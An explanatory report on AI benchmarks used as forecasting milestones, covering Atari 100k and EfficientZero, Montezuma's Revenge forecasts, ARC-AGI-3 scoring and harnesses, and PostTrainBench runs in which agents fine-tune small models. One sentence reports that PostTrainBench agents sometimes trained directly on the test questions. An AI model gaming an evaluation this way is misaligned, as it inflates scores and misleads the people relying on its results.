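# Benchmark milestones as signals of AI sample efficiency and AI-driven research

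## Milestones, trends and the two claims they are used to test

In forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), a milestone is a task or score whose achievement a forecaster treats as evidence about a larger claim. In 2026, forecasters gave special attention to two kinds. The first is an AI system learning to play a game it was not trained on, which they took as a sign that AI now needs less experience to learn something new. The second is an AI system improving a smaller AI model without human help, which they took as a sign that AI is starting to speed up AI research.

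Slay the Spire 2, a single-player card game released in March 2026, is an example of the game milestone. Each turn the player draws a hand of cards, spends a limited supply of energy to play them, and tries to do damage without dying. The blog post *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026) explains that between fights, the player picks a route across a branching map and adds cards to the deck. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, in which the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol won one of the game's randomized daily challenges. The game came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model should not have read any guide to it, though it very probably had read guides to the original Slay the Spire, from 2019. One win also doesn't show how much play the model needed to get there.

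For the research milestone, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI agent ten hours and one high-end graphics processor (GPU) to raise a small open model's score on a named test. The agent receives no starter code or training data. An agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it write files, run commands and search the web. An open model is one that anyone can download and alter.

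In one of their runs, the agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the small model was Google's Gemma 3 4B, and the test was HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The agent first tested the unmodified model on 20 problems, and the model solved none. It then searched the web for a suitable dataset and wrote a training script, with a filter to keep HumanEval's own problems out of the training data. Its first attempt used 203,178 examples, which was far too many, and hit a time limit after nearly six hours with 38% of the training done. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a training run, traced an error to a missing configuration file, and measured a score of 28.7%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The whole run took nine hours and twenty minutes and cost $4.62 in Claude usage fees. *TrainExplorer* (November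 2026), by other researchers, keeps the format, with the same limits of one GPU and ten hours.

### Why the two claims matter to forecasters

The idea behind the game milestone is the learning claim, which says that AI systems now gain more skill from each unit of experience with a task than they used to. This skill gained per unit of experience is called sample efficiency. The research claim is that AI systems already speed up AI research. Forecasters care about both claims because slow learning is a standard reason to expect human-level AI to be far off, while faster AI research is a standard reason to expect it soon.

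Both reasons came up in *AI Timelines*, a 2023 written dialogue moderated by Oliver Habryka. In it, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of the research institute Epoch AI compared their forecasts. They estimated how long it would take for AI to be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

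Erdil's estimate depended in good part on how AI systems learn. He expected systems that would be very good at some things and strangely incompetent at others, and he doubted that they could stand in for people across the economy. Cotra shared the worry in a milder form. She noted that human brains evolved for hunting on the savannah but can also run companies and build rockets, and she saw nothing like that flexibility in the language models of the time. The dialogue also contains an early version of the game milestone, a hypothetical AI that trains on platform games, adventure games and visual novels, then plays a first-person shooter decently after about an hour of experimenting with it. Erdil replied that such a demonstration in 2025 would move him substantially towards the others' earlier dates.

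In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss one reason slow learning could cause decades of delay, even though developers can train a system on whatever it lacks. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, argues that much of the training has to happen inside real organizations doing real work. An AI that books travel, for example, must encounter real failures to learn from them. Those failures take time to accumulate, and customers may not want to be test subjects. A system that could transfer its skills from games and simulations would avoid most of that delay. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count heavily against his view.

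The research claim supports earlier dates because AI that helps build better AI can speed up its own improvement. In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo thought that language models were already good enough at programming to put a large speed-up of AI research within reach, and Cotra called this the strongest candidate for drastic effects soon. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI would take over nearly all technical AI research by the end of the year. She gave a 5% chance that an AI would outperform the world's leading expert in every field by then, and saw automated research as the main route to that outcome. One claim can also be true without the other. Cotra has long thought that an AI trained directly for research engineering could speed up research while still learning new things more slowly than a person does.

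### The vocabulary

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. After many sentences about France, for instance, it learns that "Paris" is likely to follow "the capital of France is". The result is a base model, which only continues text and may well follow a question with more questions. The unmodified Gemma model that solved none of the 20 problems was a base model. Formatting may have been part of the reason it failed, since Rank and colleagues note that base models often don't give answers in the form a test requires.

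Post-training turns a base model into a useful assistant. Its main method is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Google post-trained Gemma to make the assistant version it released. The agent in the run above was also post-training Gemma, but for one narrow purpose.

Pre-training and post-training change a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. During in-context learning, the weights stay the same, and the model improves at a task using what it has read and tried so far. In the textbook example, a model sees a few English sentences with their French translations and then translates the next sentence. Cotra found that example unimpressive because the model already knew English and French and had only worked out which task it had been given. A stronger case would be an agent that starts a strange card game badly and plays it well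 some hours later. Games interest Cotra for this reason, and she writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that they are a good place to measure whether an agent can try things out and improve.

A harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and passes on its actions. Harnesses can differ substantially, even on the same benchmark. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. The Standard harness carries forward the notes a model saves as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness instead preserves the model's reasoning state and compacts long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work.

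A milestone is a task that an AI either can or cannot do by a given date. One milestone in Cotra's January post was organizing a birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of the year, from finding a date to ordering the food and the cake. A trend is a series of measurements across many models. The post includes one from METR, an organization that tests AI systems, which tracks the length of programming task that the best model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Forecasters predict a trend by extending its line, and can be wrong by a little, but a milestone has no line to extend, so they have to judge what it would take.

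### What makes a milestone informative

A milestone supports a claim to the extent that it would be unlikely if the claim were false. A fast learner could finish a famous old game, but so could a slow learner whose training data held hundreds of walkthroughs, so finishing it hardly helps to tell them apart. A slow learner would have much more trouble with a game released after its training, so finishing that game is stronger evidence of fast learning. Forecasters express the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

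Designers of game tests focus on the denominator of that ratio. For *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI's researchers wanted an obscure game, so that models would not know it from training, and one where AI starts out weak but nothing obvious stops it from improving. They wanted long play that mixes strategy and tactics, because AI systems already handle many one-off puzzles. They also preferred text, so that poor vision could not be the main explanation for poor play. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a stricter design. The foundation had new games made for the test, gives the player neither rules nor a goal, and counts the actions the player takes to finish each level. Trying everything blindly takes many actions, so a good score should require the player to have understood something.

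The research milestone needs the same scrutiny, and the denominator of its ratio is harder to make small. Many recipes for fine-tuning small models are available online, and a competent coding assistant could follow one and get a respectable gain even if AI did nothing to speed up research at the leading companies. Published recipes would explain less of the result if an agent outperformed the model's own developer. Even then, as Rank and colleagues point out, the developer was trying to build a general-purpose assistant, while the agent was trying to do well on a single test.

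A milestone that fails to arrive is also evidence. In a later comment on *AI Timelines*, Cotra observed that if AI assistants able to shop and book meetings had arrived in 2024, everyone would have counted them as a reason for earlier dates, so their absence has to be some reason for later ones. Forecasters should make their dates much later if they thought such assistants had to come before superintelligence, but barely change them if they thought companies might skip the assistants.

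There is also a bias in which milestones people write down. Cotra picked hers partly because they were easy to specify, and she thinks this made them easier for AI than other work of similar importance. Narayanan makes a related complaint about forecasting in general, that questions with a clean yes or no answer tend to be very narrow. He would rather set out rival views of the world, collect many indicators for each, and judge which view fits better. This is less precise, but the claims at issue here are too broad for any single yes-or-no question to settle.

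### From a score to a date

Three inferences separate a benchmark score from a date for human-level AI, and each has a gap in it.

Benchmark scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that training inflated scores on its two earlier puzzle sets, whether or not developers intended it. A developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train on the worked solutions. After millions of repetitions, little in the real test is new. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, whose reasoning used the puzzles' number code for colours although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. Agents in PostTrainBench sometimes trained directly on the test questions.

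A low score can mislead too. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled these with little trouble, which suggests that some of the difficulty of the originals lies in seeing the grid rather than learning the rules. The text versions matched the originals only roughly, however, because part of the puzzle logic is inherently spatial. Scores also depend on the harness. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports two very different ARC-AGI-3 scores for the same model under two harnesses. Examining how models play can partly address these problems. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces to find out how the models had reached their scores.

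Even when a benchmark measures a real ability, that ability may not support the larger claim. An agent may learn strange games quickly but still be slow to learn a job, where it can't start over after a mistake. Epoch AI calls games a reasonable proxy, arguing that figuring something out from scratch is much the same activity in a game, a new job or a scientific problem. Narayanan puts more weight on the consequences of errors, which are close to nil in a game but can be serious when an agent spends someone's money. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to treat a very high score on its own benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, as proof of artificial general intelligence, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports. On the research side, fine-tuning a small model towards a fixed target doesn't test the ability to choose what to work on. It also doesn't directly measure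 uplift, which is how much faster a research group gets with AI help than without.

A forecaster who fully accepts one of the claims still has to turn it into a date. Kokotajlo said in 2023 that with an AI engineer thinking at ten times human speed, research at OpenAI might go something like ten times faster. Habryka asked how much extra engineers would help if most progress came from using more computing power. Cotra expected the tenfold gain eventually, after companies had reorganized their work around the new systems. She and Kokotajlo agreed that they differed over quantities and hardly at all over the general picture, but their median forecasts were nine years apart.

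Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores do not close this gap either. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey in which several hundred people had predicted benchmark scores for 2025. Their combined forecast was about right, and their median date for human-level AI was 2030. But those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the survey's questions as those who expected it later, so the accuracy of the combined forecast does not show that 2030 is on track.

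## What sample efficiency means and how Atari games measured it

Sample efficiency is the skill a learner gains per unit of experience. Researchers measure it either by giving every learner the same amount of experience and comparing their scores, or by setting a target score and comparing how much experience each learner needs to reach it. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) took the first approach, giving every algorithm the same small number of moves and counting the one with the best score as the most sample-efficient.

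### What counts as experience

Measuring sample efficiency requires choosing a unit of experience, and the choice can change the result. In September 2026, an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play through Portal, a puzzle game set in three-dimensional rooms. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* explains that the game stayed paused while the model worked out its next inputs. The run took about 24 hours with the pauses and about two without them. The model made 3,336 tool calls, at a list price of $571. A person who finished Portal in two hours would match the model in game time but take about 22 fewer hours in real time. If the model's training data also counted as experience, it would probably include many guides to Portal, which came out in 2007.

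Test designers decide this themselves. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that change the state of the game, so computation between moves doesn't count, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Atari researchers count play time. By that measure, the best-known game programs of the 2010s learned extremely slowly. Ye and colleagues note that AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, played 21 million games in training. A professional playing five games a day would need about 11,500 years to play that many.

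"Algorithmic progress" in AI usually means that a newer method reaches the same performance with less computation, which it can do without learning more from each example. Sometimes learning more from the same data takes more computation. For example, a game-playing program can train repeatedly on its recorded games, which gets more skill out of the same two hours of play but uses more computing time. An industry that cares mostly about its computing bill has little reason to do this when new data is cheap.

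How we count experience also depends on whether the learner's weights change. An Atari program stores what it learns in its weights, so its experience is its training data. For a language model that learns only in context, the relevant experience begins when the game starts. The same model may have needed an enormous collection of text to learn to write but can then pick up an invented notation from three examples, so it can look slow or fast depending on which experience we count.

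### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience, and how much the tasks differ from what it has encountered before. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and practise equally on tasks they could not have prepared for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

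Chollet wanted to discount skill on its own because developers can produce it by building in knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with the chess computer Deep Blue, or by adding training data. OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that stores a good action for each of a vast number of game situations. For a new situation, it returns the action stored for the most similar old one. With unlimited play to fill it, such a table could "solve" any video game while having almost no ability to deal with anything new.

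Chollet's formal definition of intelligence separates the intelligent system from the skill programs it produces. During training, the system sees situations, produces a program to respond to them, and revises the program after receiving a score and feedback. In evaluation, the final program responds to new situations without further help from the system. Skill is the program's average score in evaluation, while intelligence is a property of the process that produced the program. Chollet compares a finished program to the ink and paper of a written proof, which are not themselves intelligent.

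On this account, a fair test uses tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. It also assumes only knowledge that people have at birth or soon after, such as knowing that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and how to compare small numbers. Chollet would not give the test to a system with more built-in knowledge than that.

Chollet presents this as a useful definition, not the only true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. It also raises the question of which efficiency Chollet means. A forecaster doesn't need to settle the first dispute, because the learning claim is about efficient learning whether or not that counts as intelligence, but still has to choose the unit of experience.

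### Two hours of play per game

In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen. It trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 925 hours of play. For comparison, a professional games tester practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes, with the sound off. Grace (2020) quotes these conditions in *Atari early* and doubts that such testers were top players, because a quick online search turns up higher scores for some of the games.

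The Atari 100k benchmark, which dates from 2019, cut the program's practice to roughly what the tester had. It consists of 26 games. In each, the program gets 100,000 steps, and each step holds one action for four frames, so the total is 400,000 frames, or just under two hours. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) uses the same limits. Because points mean different things in different games, researchers convert them to a human-normalized score:

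$$\text{human-normalized score} = \frac{\text{program's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

Random button presses therefore score 0% and the tester scores 100%. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the reference values, which are fixed for each game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, random play earns 1.7 points and the tester earned 30.5, so a program that earned 16.1 points would score 50%.

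EfficientZero, the algorithm that Ye and colleagues introduced, was the first to beat the tester on both the mean and the median. They built it on MuZero, an earlier DeepMind algorithm that plans inside a model of the game which it learns as it plays. The method runs in a cycle:

1. A neural network compresses the latest screens into a list of numbers, called the state.
2. A search program tries out sequences of button presses in the learned model. For each press the model predicts the next state and any reward. The search spends most of its effort on sequences that look promising.
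3. The program picks a move according to how often the search tried each one, plays it in the real game, and stores the result.
4. Training on the stored play adjusts the networks to predict the rewards, the moves that the search favoured, and how many points are likely to follow. Better predictions then make the next search better.

MuZero did badly with only two hours of play, and Ye and colleagues made three changes to it to create EfficientZero. The most important changed how the model of the game learns. MuZero's model learned only from rewards, preferred moves and estimates of future points, which carry little information, especially in a game that seldom awards points. EfficientZero also compares the state it predicted with the state computed from the actual next screen, and trains its networks to make the two more similar. This comparison provides feedback on at least a few hundred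 numbers at every step, even when the player scores nothing.

Another change in EfficientZero was to predict the total reward over the next several steps, because the exact timing of a reward is hard to predict. If a Pong player's paddle stays still while the ball heads past it, anyone can see that the player will lose the point, but it is hard to tell on exactly which frame.

The remaining change dealt with out-of-date recordings. To teach the network how good a position is, MuZero adds up the rewards recorded over the next *k* steps and then adds an estimate of what follows:

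$$\text{target} = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k V$$

Each *r* is a recorded reward, *V* is the estimate, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. An earlier, weaker version of the program chose the recorded moves, so EfficientZero uses fewer recorded steps for older recordings, and it replaces the last term with the result of a new search by the current network.

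When Ye and colleagues removed the state comparison, the mean score fell from 194% to 88%. Removing either of the other changes left it just under 150%. They report these results for EfficientZero and earlier algorithms:

| Algorithm | Play per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2 hours | 44% | 14% |
| MuZero | 2 hours | 56% | 23% |
| SPR (previous best) | 2 hours | 70% | 42% |
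| EfficientZero | 2 hours | 194% | 109% |
| DQN | 925 hours | 220% | 96% |

EfficientZero's performance was less even than its averages suggest. It scored 414 points in Breakout, about 1,430% of the tester's level, and without that game the mean would be about 145%. The median is the average of the two middle results, 116% in Pong and 102% in Q\*bert, and the next result down was only 74%, in Freeway. EfficientZero beat the tester in 14 of the 26 games. After two hours of play, it had learned almost nothing about Seaquest, where it reached 2.5% of the tester's level, or Private Eye, where it scored 97 points to the tester's 69,571.

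Progress since then has also been patchy. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the approach to continuous control, where an action can take any value in a range, as in steering a simulated robot. *NASDAQ* (2026), named after the learning algorithm it introduces, compares five other systems on Atari 100k. One of them, DreamerV3, did better than EfficientZero in Battle Zone and Boxing but scored only 10 in Breakout and 0 in Freeway. None of the five reached 1,200 points in Alien, where the tester scored 7,128. Researchers still use the benchmark to compare new methods, as *From Observations to Events* (2026) does.

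Even the best of these results supports only a narrow version of the learning claim, because Ye and colleagues trained a separate network from scratch for each game. The Breakout network cannot play Pong, although both games involve hitting a ball with a paddle. In Chollet's terms, the 26 networks are skill programs, and the training algorithm that produced them is what learned quickly. The algorithm's designers also knew the 26 games in advance and could tune it to them, which Chollet's rules forbid.

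The comparison was unfair to EfficientZero in another respect, because the tester already had a working visual system and years of experience with moving objects, while each network had to learn even to interpret the screen. People new to an Atari game usually beat random play within a minute, and much of that advantage comes from what they already knew.

### What forecasters asked about Atari

Katja Grace, John Salvatier and their collaborators surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers for AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Among other things, they asked when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. One task, "Atari fifty", was to outperform human novices on half of all Atari games after only 20 minutes of play and with no game-specific knowledge. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance of being feasible within two years, 50% within five and 90% within ten, or by 2026.

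EfficientZero appeared a little over five years after the survey and looked close to meeting the description, although its headline scores came after two hours of play, six times the limit. If its scores had risen in a straight line, the mean at 20 minutes would have been about a third of the tester's level. That might be enough to beat a novice, but the survey didn't say how good a novice is. A few very high scores also raised the mean, whereas the task required success in half the games. Levermore (2023), who reviewed all 32 forecasts for AI Impacts, judged that nobody had met this one by February 2023. He counted only public achievements.

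Grace's 2020 analysis covered a different task from the same survey, outperforming professional testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. The median respondent gave that a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. In 2020 DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline in all 57 games of the usual benchmark. Grace concluded that the task was more likely than not already feasible, several years before 2026.

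To mark the item as met, Grace had to interpret several words. The Atari 2600 alone has hundreds of games, so 57 are not literally "all" of them. However, researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a longer list, so she thought a program that could play these could probably play the rest. She found "game-specific knowledge" ambiguous but thought Agent57 used none under the likely interpretations. The survey defined a task as "feasible" if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to try. Three years later, Levermore marked the same item as not met. They probably disagreed mostly because Grace inferred what a laboratory could do, while Levermore looked for a published result.

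This item set no limit on practice. A program could have met it after centuries of simulated play, so whether a program met it early is not evidence about sample efficiency. Each version of the question also received only about 20 responses.

Levermore found that the respondents' forecasts were fairly accurate overall. They had expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be achieved, and he judged that 10 had been. Text generation and coding had progressed faster than expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. Predictions about learning speed can be hard to score, even for the person who made them. Miles Brundage gave "more efficient Atari learning" a 70% chance and later scored it as true, but noted some ambiguity about how many frames the programs had used and when in training researchers had tested them.

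### Montezuma's Revenge

One Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, became a forecasting subject of its own. The player explores a maze of underground rooms and has to climb ladders, dodge enemies and fetch a key before earning any points, so a program that learns from points gets almost no feedback. *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) places the game among problems where feedback is rare or misleading. It is not one of the 26 games in Atari 100k.

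OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* splits the difficulty into two parts: finding a sequence of actions that earns a reward, and remembering that sequence and adapting it to slightly different situations. OpenAI's researchers avoided most of the first part by starting their program's practice from points inside a recorded demonstration. Later in 2018, another OpenAI system found 22 of the 24 rooms in the first level, and occasionally all 24, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that's better at Montezuma's Revenge than humans*. After that, the harder task was exploring the rooms after only a little play.

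Users of Metaculus, a website where people forecast dates and quantities, have predicted several versions of this milestone. Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017) stopped taking forecasts in August 2018 with an estimate of June 2019. In Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021), the median forecast for the best score by February 2023 was 1.08 million. The actual best score was 43,791, the bottom of the question's range. The median forecast was about 25 times too high, although a record can also go unbroken because nobody is trying to break it.

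Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) adds a limit of 30 minutes. An earlier version of the page shows a median forecast of July 2025 from 58 people. The median had moved to January 2026 when 61 people had made forecasts. Both dates have passed, and the question can run until 2035.

The game is also part of one of the site's best-known questions, on when "weakly general AI" will arrive. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* requires a single system to pass a version of the Turing test, score 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to, and do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The system must also learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play. It has to be unified enough to, for example, describe what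 it sees in the game or explain its reasoning on an exam problem. In February 2021, Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* gave the forecast as 2036 and described the game condition as playing without excessive training data. By July 2026 the question was still open, and the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028.

A hundred hours is about fifty times the allowance in Atari 100k, so the limit is not especially strict. It makes sense for a program that starts the game with no prior training. But a language model trained on much of the web has very probably been trained on walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge, and the wording doesn't specify whether that training counts toward the hundred hours. For the SAT, the question does limit prior exposure, allowing fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Meeting that limit may be harder for a model trained on web text than doing well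 on the exam. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote.

### When a model plays a new game well at once

Sample efficiency concerns how much a model improves with practice. If a pre-trained model wins a game released yesterday on its first attempt, the win measures the ability it had before playing, and a model that starts out good has little room to improve. A second model that loses its first five games and wins the sixth would have a worse record but would give much better evidence of learning.

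If we count the pre-training data, we reach the opposite conclusion, that the model learned the game very slowly, from a vast amount of text. The same count for a person would include childhood, but nobody says that an adult who learns a card game in an evening took thirty years to learn it.

Chollet's definition partly addresses this by discounting skill that comes from prior knowledge. A model that has read guides to the first Slay the Spire deserves less credit for winning the sequel than for winning a game unlike anything in its training. But the definition doesn't settle where learning begins for a language model. If pre-training is the intelligent system, the finished model is only a skill program, and the new game is part of its evaluation. If the model and its notes together are the intelligent system, each strategy it writes down is a skill program, and its early games are training.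 In-context learning counts as learning only on the second reading, which is the one that game milestones depend on. To use that reading, testers have to record the score at every attempt so they can separate the model's starting level from its improvement.

Prior knowledge doesn't guarantee a good start, either. *AtariBench* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, on 20 Atari games. Agents trained on the particular game were available for 16 of these, and they came first in 14. The vision-language models' training data probably included text about many of the games, since people have been writing about them for decades, but text about Pong can't replace practice at timing a shot. The result compares skill rather than speed of learning, because the specialized agents had already been trained.

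Whether to count pre-training data when measuring sample efficiency depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. Narayanan's travel-booking agent would take a long time to develop because it has to make mistakes with real customers. A model that is already competent when it starts the job avoids those mistakes just as well as one that learns quickly, so for his argument only experience on the job should count. Pre-training helps less where little has been written down, as with a firm's unwritten procedures or an unsolved research problem. There the model has to improve while it works, and winning a familiar kind of game on the first attempt is weak evidence that it can.

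## ARC-AGI-3: learning unfamiliar games in few actions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how a player handles games that nobody has written about. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, announced it on 25 March 2026. The benchmark counts the actions a player uses while working out a game for the first time, so it tests the learning claim more directly than Atari 100k does.

### The games

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. On each turn, the player can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell, or undo the last move, though not every game offers all of these. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are, or what counts as winning. A language model gets the grid as text and is told in a short prompt that it is playing a game and should try to win.

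Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial easy enough that random moves sometimes complete it, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned so far. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player that has learned only how to move through the maze will not get far once it has to deal with the guards.

The designers tried to remove anything players could already know from elsewhere. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable objects such as keys and flowers, and green never means "go". The foundation publishes only a four-character code for each game, because the game's informal name could give away the goal. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes a test for games that are too alike. If one program can solve two games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games probably share too much.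 Software also made a million random moves in each game, and the designers required that these moves beat no level after the tutorial.

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. The 25 public ones show people what the benchmark is like, and the foundation deliberately made them easier. It holds back two other sets of 55 games each, which use a wider range of mechanics. Companies' models play the semi-private set through the companies' own servers, which creates a small risk of leaks. The fully private set is for a prize competition.

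### How people did

To find out how many actions people need, the foundation recruited 486 members of the public for 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. It paid each person $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level.

The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that a few people out of ten solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, puts human scores reliably above 90%. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. Some failures probably reflect low effort, since the median unsuccessful attempt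 lasted 5.9 minutes and testers could spend 20 minutes on a game before staff asked them to wrap up.

The foundation sets the human baseline for each level at roughly the median number of actions used by the people who finished it. This excludes people who gave up, so a model that matches the baseline does as well as a typical successful player, who is better than a typical player.

### The scoring rule

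The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model finishes it in *a* actions, the model's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% on that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. The cap keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from outweighing the others. As printed, the formula allows a level score of up to 132% (1.15 squared), though the foundation's text gives the maximum as 115%.

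Later levels count for more in a game's score. In the foundation's example of a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on up to 5, for a total of 15. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, so a model that finishes only the first three levels can get at most 6/15, or 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

In official runs, the foundation saves money by stopping a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The model that needs 100 actions where people need 10 would therefore score zero, because the foundation would stop it at 50.

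These rules can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose each new version of a model needs half as many actions as the last, going from eight times the human number to four times, twice and then the same number. Its scores would be 0%, 6%, 25% and 100%. The weights have a similar effect when a model gets further into each game:

| Levels finished, out of five | Score at human pace | Score with twice the actions |
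|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 40% | 10% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 100% | 25% |

But squaring can't explain most of the rise in 2026, and a simple count of finished levels would probably have risen steeply too. A model that finished every level just inside the cutoff would score about 4%, so the early models that scored below 1% were leaving most levels unfinished. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model that understands a game usually plays it about as efficiently as people do, and a model that doesn't understand it makes no progress. The foundation had expected AI systems to learn to finish the games but still use many more actions than people.

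### The scores so far

In the first results, from March, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, according to The Decoder. The baseline was then the second-best of ten human players, and the score for each level was capped at 100%. In April the foundation switched to the more lenient baseline and cap described above, which put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. A more lenient baseline should raise every score, but GPT-5.4's fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, so something else probably changed.

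The table shows later scores on the semi-private games under the foundation's two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company, while the Provider Adapter varies with each company's memory features.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| By May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
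| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

After GPT-5.6 Sol's result, Alberto remarked that if the line on the chart continued, the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year. It was saturated by September with the Provider Adapter, but the best score on the Standard harness was still about 19 points short in December.

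The December scores come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, an article on a small technology news site, and are less certain than the rest. Faisal also reports that Tufa Labs won the prize competition with 72.56%. The runner-up's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, confirms that the foundation announced the results on 4 December and that the runner-up finished 1.40 points behind the winner. The press release doesn't cover the companies' models.

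### What each harness lets a model remember

By July, OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8% on simple-looking puzzles. They found that much of the discrepancy came from the official harness. After every action, the harness deleted the private text in which the model had worked through the problem, so the model could see only its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them.

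The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, and each cell takes at least one character, so the model could see at most about forty grids. In a long game, it would no longer see the early levels, where it had learned the basic rules.

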